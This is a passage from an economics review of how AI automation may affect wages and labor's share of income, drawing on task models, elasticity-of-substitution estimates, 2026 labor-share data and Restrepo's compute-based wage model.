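Beyond this threshold, labor and capital earn the same return, even though some tasks still require people. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and machines that can do the work of another 100, and 80 percent of tasks are automated. Output is highest when these 200 units of work are spread evenly across tasks, so the human-only tasks need 40 people. The other 60 work on tasks that machines do equally well, so they earn what a machine earns. People in the human-only tasks can't earn more, because any of the 60 would take their jobs for slightly less. Automating more tasks then changes neither output nor wages, because a machine is no cheaper than a person.

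The threshold doesn't depend on the task elasticity. The wage falls to the machine's return once the remaining human tasks can no longer occupy all workers, however essential those tasks are. Jones and Tonetti's weak links therefore protect wages only while they provide enough work for everyone. The example also assumes that any worker can do any human task. In an extension where skills differ, Korinek and Suh find that a shrinking group of "superstar" workers can earn ever more while automation devalues the work of the majority.

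More capital postpones the threshold but makes the fall in wages steeper. In Korinek and Suh's second case, there is ten times as much capital as labor and the task elasticity is 0.2, so tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. The wage climbs from 1 to about 6.8 by the time machines can do 82 percent of tasks. It drops to 1.6 by 90 percent and returns to 1 at the threshold of 10/11, or about 91 percent, a fall of about 85 percent from the peak. Between the peak and the threshold, the labor share drops from 84 percent to 9 percent, while output reaches eleven times its starting level. Wages rise faster and faster over the first four fifths of this process, so rising wages during partial automation are weak evidence about what happens near the end.

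In both cases the wage returns to 1 and goes no lower. People in this model can do every task unaided, so a firm could always employ only people and get one unit of output from each. But this floor is what a worker would produce in an economy without machines, which is presumably far below what workers in rich countries earn now.

The two cases are illustrations that start from an economy without automation. To represent a modern economy, Korinek and Suh assume that machines already do 61 percent of tasks and that there are 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labor. With a task elasticity of 0.5, this gives a labor share of 66 percent. The threshold is then at 82 percent, well above the current 61 percent, but the wage peaks at 58 percent. This economy has therefore already passed the peak, and further automation lowers the wage unless capital grows too. Capital does grow in the scenarios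 where Korinek and Suh let people save and invest, and wages keep rising in some of them.

### Are new jobs made of old tasks?

Korinek and Suh's model has no reinstatement effect because it defines tasks much more narrowly than economists' data do. The tasks in those data are large bundles. For example, "Teach theories of economics", one of the tasks listed for economists in O*NET, an American database of occupations, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions and noticing from students' faces that they are lost. Korinek and Suh break work down into "atomistic" tasks, each of which uses basic functions of the human brain. They argue that, at that level, innovation only combines old elements in new ways. Writing instructions for AI systems became a job after generative AI appeared, but it consists of things people already did, namely deciding what they want, writing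 it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again.

If this is right, the past offers only limited reassurance. New jobs could restore the demand for labor because earlier machines could do only a few of the elementary tasks, so almost any new combination of tasks included something that needed a person. Once machines can do all the elementary tasks, they can do a new job as soon as someone invents it. The record of reinstatement since 1947, including the years when it was strongest, comes entirely from the period when machines could do few of these tasks.

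The argument is weaker for the years before that. Korinek and Suh assume that each elementary task keeps the same weight in production, whatever jobs people invent. But new jobs can change the weights. If cheap diagnosis led hospitals to hire more people to sit with frightened patients, that old task would gain weight and demand for labor would rise, even though no new elementary task had appeared. This would have the same effect as reinstatement, but the static model excludes it by assumption. It could keep wages up for as long as machines can't do, or do much worse than people, some of the tasks for which demand is growing.

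## How easily does capital replace labor?

Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ, since the early 1960s, and most estimates are below one. If those estimates are right, adding capital raises labor's share of income. AI could then lower that share only by changing σ or through some channel other than adding capital.

### Why the same data fit different elasticities

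To estimate σ, an economist looks at how capital per worker responds when the wage w changes relative to the rental price of capital r. If A_L and A_K stand for the productivity of labor and capital, the CES model implies

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(A_L/A_K)

Nobody observes the last term, which makes σ hard to estimate. Suppose that over forty years wages double relative to the rental price of machines, and firms triple the number of machines per worker. If technology favored neither input, σ is about 1.6. But if an hour of work became 4.5 times as productive relative to a machine, σ is 0.5. When workers and machines are complements, more productive workers need more machines, so firms would have bought many of the extra machines even at unchanged prices. As Oberfield and Raval (2021) note, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that a history of output, inputs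 and marginal products cannot determine the elasticity on its own.

Estimates of σ therefore depend heavily on what is assumed about technology. Raval (2019), in *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?*, estimates σ from data on American manufacturing between 1970 and 2010. He gets 1.9 if he assumes that technology favored neither input, 0.56 if he allows it to favor one of them at a constant rate, and 0.69 if he allows that rate to change. The two lower estimates are much less precise, and the confidence interval around 0.56 runs from 0.05 to 1.07.

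Another drawback of removing the trend is that it leaves mostly short-lived price movements. A firm may not rebuild a factory in response to a wage change that lasts two years, so the estimate may be closer to a short-run elasticity. Chirinko and Mallick looked only at long-run movements in American industries and still found values between 0.40 and 0.65, according to Raval.

*Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity* (Young 2025) uses newer statistical tools to recover the productivity of each input from the time series. Jones and Tonetti put Young's estimate of σ at around 0.4 to 0.5. Young also finds that the productivities of capital and labor trade off against each other, perhaps because firms move tasks between people and machines. If so, productivity, the unobserved term in the equation, responds to prices, and an estimate that separates the effects of productivity and prices leaves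 out part of how capital replaces labor.

### Countries and factories

Comparing countries avoids relying on one country's history. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate σ at 1.25 from differences between countries in how capital prices changed. These differences build up over decades, so they are more likely to capture the long-run response. Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute half of the global fall in the labor share to cheaper capital goods.

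Whether cheaper capital lowers or raises the labor share depends on which estimate of σ is right. If the rental price of capital falls by 25 percent relative to wages, a labor share of 67 percent drops to about 65 percent when σ is 1.25 but rises to about 70 percent when σ is 0.5.

Raval has two objections to the cross-country estimate. First, it requires that any differences between countries in how fast capital's productivity grew were unrelated to capital prices. Second, most countries import nearly all their capital goods, so capital prices fell further in some countries partly because their governments opened up to trade, which can change the labor share for other reasons. Both objections seem strong, though neither shows that the true figure is below one.

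Factory data provide better variation in prices. Raval (2018) compares American manufacturing plants in places with different wages. These differences last for many years, so plants have had time to adjust to them. His estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor range from 0.3 to 0.5. They would be wrong if workers in high-wage places were also more productive for reasons the data don't capture, but he gets similar results using only wage differences that come from local swings in demand.

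A factory's elasticity is not the economy's, however. When wages rise, factories that rely heavily on machinery gain a cost advantage, and customers move to them. The economy then uses more capital per worker even if no factory changes its methods. For an economy with one industry, Oberfield and Raval derive

economy's σ = (1 − φ) × factory's σ + φ × (elasticity of demand for a factory's product)

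The weight φ lies between zero and one and grows as factories differ more in capital intensity. If the elasticity of demand were 4, a weight of only 6 percent would raise the elasticity from 0.5 at the factory level to about 0.7 for the economy. Oberfield and Raval estimate about 0.7 for American manufacturing. For India, where factories differ far more, the same factory-level and demand elasticities give 1.1. An economy's elasticity can therefore exceed one even if its machines are not unusually good at replacing people.

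The measured elasticity also depends on whether the price of labor or the price of capital changes. Suppose a hotel responds to higher wages by hiring an outside cleaning company. Its payroll shrinks and its capital per employee rises, even though no machine has replaced a worker. Ruzic (2023), in *Factor-Biased Outsourcing*, finds that such outsourcing makes the capital-labor ratio respond 30 to 80 percent more strongly to the price of labor than to the price of capital. Studies based on wages therefore tend to report higher elasticities than studies based on capital prices. The response to capital prices is more relevant to a fall in the price of AI.

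### What the estimates add up to

Two meta-analyses put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below one. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) uses 2,419 US estimates from 77 studies and finds a long-run value between 0.45 and 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) uses 3,186 estimates from 121 studies in many countries. The mean of these estimates is 0.9, close to the value of one that the Cobb-Douglas function assumes, but it falls to 0.5 after correction for publication bias.

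The bias arises because a negative elasticity makes no economic sense. If the true value is 0.5 and the data are noisy, a researcher is as likely to get −0.2 as 1.2. She will probably discard the first result and look for a better specification, but she has no such reason to doubt the second. Reported estimates from imprecise studies are therefore too high on average. Gechert and colleagues find this pattern and use it to estimate the elasticity that a perfectly precise study would find. Several correction methods give values between 0.43 and 0.55.

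They also calculate that the literature would imply an elasticity of 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6, if every study followed best practice. Two choices are enough to produce this figure: preferring comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and using information about the price of capital. The first choice gives less weight to cross-country evidence, which is the basis for Karabarbounis and Neiman's 1.25. It may also miss some of the substitution when customers switch from one industry's products to another's. So 0.3 is probably too low for the economy as a whole, and Oberfield and Raval's 0.7 seems a better guide to the national labor share.

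Knoblach and colleagues attribute most of the variation in estimates of the elasticity to how researchers model technological change, whereas Gechert and colleagues find that these assumptions have little systematic effect. Both meta-analyses reject an elasticity of one.

### The reply to Piketty

Thomas Piketty's main prediction in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* was that capital owners would take a growing share of income as economic growth slowed. This requires an elasticity of substitution (σ) above one. In his model, the ratio of capital to yearly output settles at the savings rate divided by the growth rate. If people save 12 percent of output and growth falls from 3 percent to 1 percent, capital rises from 4 to 12 times output. If capital's share of income starts at 30 percent, tripling the ratio raises that share to about 43 percent when σ is 1.5 but lowers it to 10 percent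 when σ is 0.5.

Piketty inferred an elasticity of 1.3 to 1.6 from the fact that capital's share and the capital-output ratio fell together in the first half of the twentieth century and rose together after 1980. Raval points out that Piketty measures capital at its market value, which grows when house prices rise even if nobody builds a house. Without capital gains, the fall and later rise in the capital-output ratio disappear in all four countries for which Piketty has long records. Piketty's elasticity also applies to output after depreciation. Converted to the usual gross measure, it becomes 1.7 to 2.1, compared with a median of 0.54 in the studies that Raval collects.

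The standard reply became that accumulating capital lowers its return so much that labor's share rises. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) describes past accumulation as self-correcting for this reason. If the labor share fell anyway, something other than accumulation must have pushed it down, such as automation, higher markups or trade.

The reply is convincing about Piketty's mechanism, but it doesn't rule out AI lowering the labor share, because automation can do so even when σ is below one.

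### Do past estimates apply to AI?

Yango notes that direct estimates of the elasticity between labor and AI are scarce, and extrapolates from estimates for capital in general. Yango's model sets the elasticity at 2 and puts the threshold for falling wages at about 3, far above a typical estimate of 0.5 for capital. But that estimate covers all the capital that firms own, including forklifts and office buildings, which can't do cognitive work, so it may understate how easily AI can replace labor.

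Studies that separate the types of capital find that some replace labor much more easily than others. Using data on Korean firms, Aum and Shin estimate an elasticity of 0.6 between equipment and labor but 1.6 between software and labor. Jerbashian (2024), in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, finds the same division in nine European countries between 1996 and 2020, where information technology and intellectual property together are substitutes for labor and traditional capital is a complement. Software is the type of capital in the historical data most similar to AI, so 1.6 is a better starting point than 0.5, though it is still well below Yango's threshold.

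The income share of computers points the other way. Jones and Tonetti show that it rose to 4.3 percent of American business income in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power has grown enormously. The price of computing power fell faster than its use rose, as they would expect if the elasticity is below one. The share fell even though firms kept finding new tasks for computers, which strengthens the evidence. But the income could have gone to other capital rather than to workers. Jerbashian finds that information technology and intellectual property are complements, so cheaper computers may have raised the return on the patents and programs that firms use with them.

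The more basic problem with extrapolation is that past machines needed operators. A warehouse with ten drivers has little use for an eleventh forklift, so the return on additional forklifts falls quickly. If AI could drive the forklifts, the eleventh would be worth almost as much as the tenth, until the warehouse ran out of space or goods to move. The low elasticity in the historical record partly reflects the need for human operators, which AI might remove.

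In Korinek and Suh's model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ, can jump abruptly at the threshold where workers start to earn only what machines earn. With a task elasticity of 0.5, σ below the threshold is also 0.5 at any given level of automation. Above it, output is K + L, so capital and labor are perfect substitutes and σ is infinite. An economist with excellent data from just before the threshold would estimate 0.5 and have no warning of the change. The real economy has many kinds of workers and machines, so the change would be more gradual, but an estimate from one side would still be a poor guide to σ on the other.

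Below the threshold, the measured elasticity also depends on how long firms have had to change which tasks they automate. If AI lets them do this in months rather than decades, even a study covering a short period could find a much higher elasticity than the same study would have found in 1990.

None of this shows that the elasticity will become infinite. Economic Forces accepts that AI may raise it above one, but argues that this isn't enough to support Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's forecast that labor's share will go to zero. The essay correctly notes that with a finite elasticity, capital's share could rise to 70 or 80 percent and stop there, unless capital keeps growing without limit relative to labor. But it goes too far in claiming that perfect substitution would make labor worthless however much capital there is. If a robot and a person are interchangeable, the person can still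 earn what the robot earns, though labor's share falls as robots accumulate.

A high elasticity today would not prove that AI can replace labor without limit. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* makes this point about work that people can do remotely and work they can't. Suppose customers switch easily between online and in-person tutoring companies, but every company needs some in-person staff. The measured elasticity between the two kinds of work would be high while customers were switching. Once they had all moved online, any further substitution would require the online companies to replace their remaining in-person staff with remote workers, which is hard. Oberfield and Raval's formula has the same implication, because φ, the weight on substitution between firms, shrinks to zero when all firms use the same mix of inputs.

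### Compute and researchers in AI laboratories

AI companies may offer newer evidence because they buy both compute and human thinking on a large scale. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between the two at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It compares research compute per employee with wages relative to the price of compute, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

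Whitfill and Wu first estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes. Their second estimate accounts for the growing size of the leading models. Researchers may need to test an idea at close to full scale to know whether it works on such a model, so Whitfill and Wu replace raw compute with the number of large experiments a company can afford. The estimate drops to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make experiments and staff perfect complements. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but experiments grew so fast that each one became more expensive.

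| Sample or method | Compute and staff | Large experiments and staff |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe their alternative estimates as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one and 2.58 is above it. The 2.58 estimate also has the same weakness as Raval's 1.9, because it does not account for technological change that favors compute.

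The low estimate has a worse problem. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always one third of the compute used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments at the same value for every company and year, which makes it hard to learn from the data how companies trade off experiments against staff. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The two figures are most useful for showing how much the result depends on what counts as the input.

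Even a reliable figure would not show what happens to wages, because Whitfill and Wu ask whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, not who does the thinking. They assume that people did all the thinking before 2025, then add to their model an AI that is a perfect substitute for a human researcher. If experiments and thinking were perfect complements, laboratories would always need thinking, but they could buy all of it from AI.

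*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of complementary tasks with a fixed elasticity of substitution between them. In this model, better AI both gets more research out of each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Only the second effect threatens researchers' jobs, and estimates of the elasticity between compute and staff don't measure it.

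### What would show the elasticity rising?

A further fall in the labor share would not be enough to show that capital easily replaces labor, since higher markups or a jump in oil prices could also cause it. A rise in AI spending per worker would not be enough either, because better technology can cause that whatever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor.

Price cuts would give better evidence of how easily AI replaces labor. If an AI company halves the price of a model and its customers more than double their use of it relative to the hours of labor they pay for, the elasticity of substitution between that model and labor is above one. The model has to stay the same, because if a new one is both cheaper and better, its unmeasured improvement could also explain the change in use. Customers also need time to reorganize, so their response in the first month would understate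 the elasticity.

Economists could also repeat Raval's comparison across areas with different wages, measuring AI use instead of machinery. If offices in cities with 10 percent higher wages use over 10 percent more AI per employee, and the difference isn't due to the kind of work they do, that again implies an elasticity above one. In the national accounts, an elasticity above one would also be suggested if computers' share of income rose for years while the price of computing power kept falling, a reversal of the trend since 2000.

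If AI were a perfect substitute for the workers in an occupation, their wages would follow the price of the AI that does the same work, and would fall whenever that price fell, even if demand for the work was growing.

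## Has AI begun to lower the labor share?

AI could lower the measured labor share by replacing paid work, raising profits, or adding data centers whose income goes mostly to their owners. Highfill and Samuels (2026), economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, note that the American national accounts have no line for AI. Economists therefore have to infer its effect from pay, profits and output.

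### How each effect would appear in the accounts

Suppose an insurer produces $100 million of value added and pays $60 million of it in wages. It then replaces $10 million of clerical work with a $4 million AI subscription. Value added excludes purchased services, so the insurer's value added falls to $96 million and its labor share from 60 to 52 percent. If the AI company spends $1 million of the $4 million on its own staff and keeps the rest, the two firms together have a labor share of 51 percent. Most of the fall therefore appears in insurance rather than in the technology industry. Part of the fall may be temporary, because the combined share recovers to 54 percent if competition forces the insurer to pass its $6 million saving on to customers.

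AI can also raise profits without replacing workers if it lets leading firms charge higher markups. Profit per unit sold then rises faster than labor cost per unit.

Data centers earn a lot of income with few employees, so they can lower the labor share even if everyone else's pay stays the same. The labor share falls only when the servers start to earn income. Buying them has little effect, because many are imported, and an imported server adds to GDP as investment exactly what it subtracts as an import, as Roytburg (2026) explains in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*. Net imports of large computers reached an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023.

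If firms kept importing servers at the 2026 pace and replaced each one after five years, they would eventually need $450 billion a year to cover depreciation. Nonfarm businesses produce roughly $24 trillion a year, so if they earned that $450 billion on top of existing output, their gross labor share would fall by about one percentage point, even with no job losses and no profit for owners. The labor share net of depreciation would not change. One year of purchases at that pace would produce only a fifth of the effect, or 0.2 points, so server depreciation probably explains little of the decline so far. This calculation leaves out any profit, including what American chip designers earn from the boom.

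### The dispute over the 2026 lows

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed the falling labor share in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026), given at Yale in November. He said the decline had sped up after the pandemic and had been particularly steep over the past year, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). He attributed part of the fall to changes in how the statistics divide income between labor and capital, but said a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

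Barr did not blame AI for the record low. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes him as seeing "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, along with signs that AI may be replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. Campbell's *Barr* (2026) reports that he had said in September that AI had not yet materially affected the labor market. He warned that the labor share could keep falling if a handful of companies dominate the market, but said many people could share the gains if AI becomes a cheap commodity.

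Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate AI. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring, Roytburg reports. The official figures are consistent with this. Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and much of that period came before ChatGPT. That growth is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but close to the average since 1947.

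Daco's argument doesn't rule out an AI effect on the labor share. A technology that barely raises productivity can still displace workers, and Daco thinks AI has made business more concentrated, which could raise profits at labor's expense. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* rejects technological explanations more broadly and blames slow wage growth on policies that gave employers too much power.

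Pay has clearly lagged behind productivity over the past year:

| Measure | Change, third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|
| Output per hour, nonfarm business | +2.4% |
| Hourly pay and benefits, nonfarm business | +4.2% |
| Hourly pay and benefits after consumer inflation | +0.7% |
| Labor cost per unit of output, nonfarm business | +1.8% |
| Labor cost per unit, nonfinancial corporations | −0.8% |
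| Profit per unit, nonfinancial corporations | +18.7% |

If the prices firms charge had risen as fast as consumer prices, the gap between 2.4 and 0.7 percent would have lowered the labor share by 1.7 percent, or about 0.9 percentage points. The actual change depends on those prices, which jumped in the second quarter. The estimates are also subject to revision. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a yearly productivity gain 0.3 points lower than the revised figure.

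The rise in unit profits is consistent with AI helping owners more than workers, but also with an oil shock, because nonfinancial corporations include oil producers. JPMorgan's Michael Feroli, whom Phillips quotes, finds that the return on corporate capital has been unusually high since the pandemic. That shift began too early for generative AI to have started it.

The broader measure of employees' pay and benefits also fell. It was 51.4 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026), and 49.6 percent a year later. The figures come from different editions of the accounts, so revisions may explain part of the difference.

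### Which industries lost labor share?

The recent decline in the labor share has been broad, whereas a decline caused by AI should vary between industries because AI use varies greatly between them. The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) finds falls across many detailed industries between 2019 and 2025. It attributes some role to technology and finds only limited evidence that market power rose independently of technology, though new technology may have increased it. The New York Fed economists also found that the labor share fell within industries.

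Technology includes much besides AI, and for most of this period few firms used AI. In 2025, nine in ten American businesses told the Census Bureau they did not use it to produce goods or services, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). That figure counts every firm equally regardless of size, so it understates AI's reach, but such narrow adoption could hardly have lowered the labor share in so many industries at once.

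Even if the labor share fell only in the sectors that use AI most, the fall would be hard to attribute to AI. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that, across sectors, the share of firms using AI has a correlation of 0.92 with the use of cloud computing and 0.90 with the use of specialized software, so a comparison of sectors can't separate the effect of AI from that of older digital technology.

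### Studies that measure the labor share directly

Comparing regions offers more variation. In *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) examine whether the labor share fell more where inventors patented more AI. *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour* (Minniti, Prettner and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the research, reports a sample of 238 regions in 21 countries. Each doubling of AI patents is associated with a fall of 0.5 to 1.6 percent in a region's labor share. Overall, AI may have lowered the share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points, from an average of 52 percent.

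The effect comes mainly through lower wages for workers with medium and high skills, rather than fewer jobs. But patents measure where people invent AI rather than where firms use it. The trends the study describes also end in 2017, so it can't measure the effect of language models. In later work, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) find that AI innovation lowers spending on highly skilled workers relative to low-skilled workers by nearly 7 percent. That shift can happen without any change in the labor share.

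The largest American estimate comes from Makridis and Johnston, who use records covering over 95 percent of employers from 2017 to 2024. They measure each industry's exposure by how much of its work AI could affect, based on the occupations it employed before the pandemic, and compare industries within and across states. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised output by about 10 percent by 2024, employment by 3.9 percent and the total wage bill by 4.8 percent. The labor share therefore fell while employment rose, because output grew faster than the wage bill.

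Makridis and Johnston put the resulting fall in the labor share at five percentage points, but their own figures imply a smaller one. If the share starts at 60 percent, the new share is 60 × 1.048/1.10, or 57.2 percent, a fall of 2.8 points. The result also depends heavily on the output estimate. If output had risen 7 percent instead of 10, the fall would be 1.2 points.

A more serious doubt is that the effects began in 2021. Makridis and Johnston attribute them to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, but few firms could have used such tools widely enough by then to change the output of whole industries. The industries with the most exposed occupations may instead have benefited more than others from the pandemic's shift to online business. And because the study compares industries, it can't establish how much AI lowered the national labor share.

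Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, measure AI use with workers' own reports instead of estimated exposure. They again find that output grows faster where AI use is higher, and that employment differences are positive but imprecisely estimated. The output pattern disappears when they measure AI use only by industry, and they describe the results as correlations, not effects.

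### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest sign that AI may be replacing people comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. By June 2026, employment of this age group in the more exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025.

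Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay did not adjust. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the work. We would expect this pattern if AI were displacing workers, and it is harder to explain by higher interest rates or remote work.

This evidence still does not prove a causal effect. In regressions on a panel of firms since 2018, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of people in each occupation with degrees shrinks the difference to 9 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. This adjustment may remove part of a real AI effect, since AI is good at what colleges teach, but it may also remove the effect of a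 separate slump in graduate hiring. Some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Highfill and Samuels associate AI with a shift toward younger workers, though their results depend on assumptions about when AI became widespread.

Total employment shows little damage. In the ADP sample, employment grew about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, against 6 percent overall. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, finds that unemployment since 2022 has risen 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed. But unemployment figures by occupation can miss graduates who never found a job, because they have no previous occupation to be counted under.

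A serious loss of opportunity for one group of workers can still have little effect on the labor share. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in exposed occupations in 2022, so the 19 percent shortfall amounts to at most about 1.1 percent of all jobs. As a rough calculation, if those jobs had paid the average wage and all that pay had gone to capital instead, the labor share would be about 0.6 points lower. The actual effect is probably smaller, because young workers earn less than average and some of them found other jobs.

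### How large an effect could go unnoticed?

Between 2017 and 2024, the labor share in nonfarm business fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year. At that pace it would have fallen another 0.6 points by the third quarter of 2026, but it fell 1.8. The jump in output prices in the second quarter could account for 0.8 of the remaining 1.2 points, at least temporarily. Both the earlier trend and the price effect are too uncertain to subtract exactly, so the aggregate figures are as consistent with AI having no effect as with AI having lowered the share by about one point, equivalent to some $240 billion a year in pay.

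If AI had lowered the labor share by several percentage points, the effect would be harder to overlook, because the share would have fallen further than it recently has unless something else had been raising it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* argues that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in employment, output or productivity data. It adds that tariffs, reliance on immigrant workers and over-hiring during the pandemic could also explain why occupations have diverged.

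Payroll data would probably give the earliest warning, because they arrive monthly and firms can stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. A drop in hiring that spread to workers in their thirties would be a stronger signal than a wider gap among the youngest. But payroll data don't measure output, so they can't show whether the labor share has fallen.

The best early measure of AI's effect on the labor share would be pay as a share of value added in the industries where AI can do the most work, such as software, insurance and customer support. If that share fell several percentage points while holding steady in construction and restaurants, AI would be a likely cause, particularly if the fall began well after the affected industries had adopted cloud computing. Subtracting depreciation from value added would show whether the share labor lost was going to owners or only replacing worn-out chips.

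## What is a worker paid once compute can do every task?

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* concludes that if AI could do all of every job, people would earn the value of the compute their work saves. Their wages would stop growing while the economy kept growing, so the labor share would tend to zero.

### Work, compute and two premises

Restrepo's model begins with a list of every kind of valuable work. People or AI can do each kind, and the total amount done is

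work done = human labor + (compute used / α)

Here α is the amount of compute AI needs to match one unit of human labor. Each kind of work has its own α, which is infinite if no AI can do that work. Output depends on how much of each kind of work is done, with constant returns to scale.

The first premise is that AGI exists, in the sense that every α is finite. All work can then be automated, but automating some of it may not be worthwhile because it may need enormous amounts of compute. Restrepo counts the energy behind physical work as part of compute and assumes that AI can control whatever machines it needs. He also thinks that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. In his view, a patient who prefers a human therapist would still accept an AI that was as good as the world's best therapists, knew her perfectly and was available at any hour, so he gives therapy a high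 α rather than an infinite one.

The second premise is that total compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. Because compute is finite, it stays scarce, so human work keeps some value.

Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if endless growth requires either ever more of it or an ever higher price for it. His examples include food, energy, science and defense. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow forever while the amount and price of that work stay within limits. His candidates include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

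In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the model, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a suggestion that Restrepo rename bottlenecks, since most people use the word for a step that AI can't yet do. Benzell proposes defining supplementary work as work with a task elasticity above one, but Restrepo's definition is stricter. With a task elasticity of 2, the economy can grow without more of a given task, but the value of an extra hour of it still rises with the square root of output, so the task is a bottleneck under Restrepo's definition. In a CES model with any finite elasticity, every task is a bottleneck, so supplementary work may be a smaller category than Restrepo's examples suggest.

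### How compute comes to set the wage

AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone kept doing one kind, their limited number would keep that work from growing as fast as everything else, and its price would rise without limit. At some point it would cost more than the compute that could do it instead, and firms would switch to AI.

From then on, an hour of human labor is worth exactly as much as the α units of compute that could replace it. Human work is then equivalent to extra compute, and with constant returns to scale, output is proportional to the total. If all work is a bottleneck,

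output = A × (compute + compute that workers save)

where A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. Before AGI, more compute could make workers more productive. Now the two simply add, so more compute raises output without raising what any worker contributes. People earn most by doing whatever would take AI the most compute:

wage = A × (highest α among the kinds of work that person can do)

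For example, an economy of 100 workers might produce only reports, each of which takes an hour of interviewing and an hour of writing. AI uses 8 units of compute to do the interviewing and 2 to do the writing, so a report takes 10 units and each unit is worth a tenth of a report. A worker earns 0.2 reports for an hour of writing, which saves 2 units, and 0.8 reports for an hour of interviewing, which saves 8, so all 100 choose to interview.

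| Compute | Reports per hour | Hourly wage, in reports | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 180 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 1,080 | 0.8 | 7% |
| 100,000 | 10,080 | 0.8 | 0.8% |

Supplementary work that only people do pays less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, since otherwise firms would automate it. Restrepo explains that so many people are available for this work that its price never rises enough to justify using compute. A potter might therefore keep her job forever, but her pay could never rise above a fixed ceiling.

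### Why comparative advantage does not prevent this

Under David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, two countries both gain from trade when each concentrates on what it does relatively best, even if one is better at making everything. The same logic seems to apply to people and AI. If AI's advantage over people is smaller in interviewing than in writing, AI should write, people should interview, and the interviewers should share in the growth.

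This happens while compute is scarce. With 200 units, AI writes 100 reports an hour and people do the 100 interviews. If firms used another 1,000 units for writing, they would have 500 more hours of writing but no more interviews to write up, so they use AI for interviewing too. People still specialize in interviews, but AI now does the same work, and its cost sets their wage.

Ricardo's theory allows for this outcome. As Restrepo points out, it predicts only that at least one of the two countries specializes. A large enough country produces both goods, and its costs determine the price at which the smaller one trades. Comparative advantage therefore explains why people would still have work to do, but it doesn't guarantee that their pay would grow.

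### How much compute would it take?

Once AGI exists, no firm pays more for a worker than for the compute that could do the same work, and every unit of compute earns the same price. This puts an upper bound on the labor share:

labor share ≤ human compute / (total compute + human compute)

Human compute means the compute that could replace every worker, each at the most demanding work they can do. Restrepo estimates it from the computing power of the human brain, which he puts at between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second. Four billion workers at 10^16 each come to 4 × 10^25. The bound reaches one half only when total compute matches that figure, which is 40,000 times Restrepo's estimate of the current total, 10^21. He also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54, which would reduce labor's share to almost zero.

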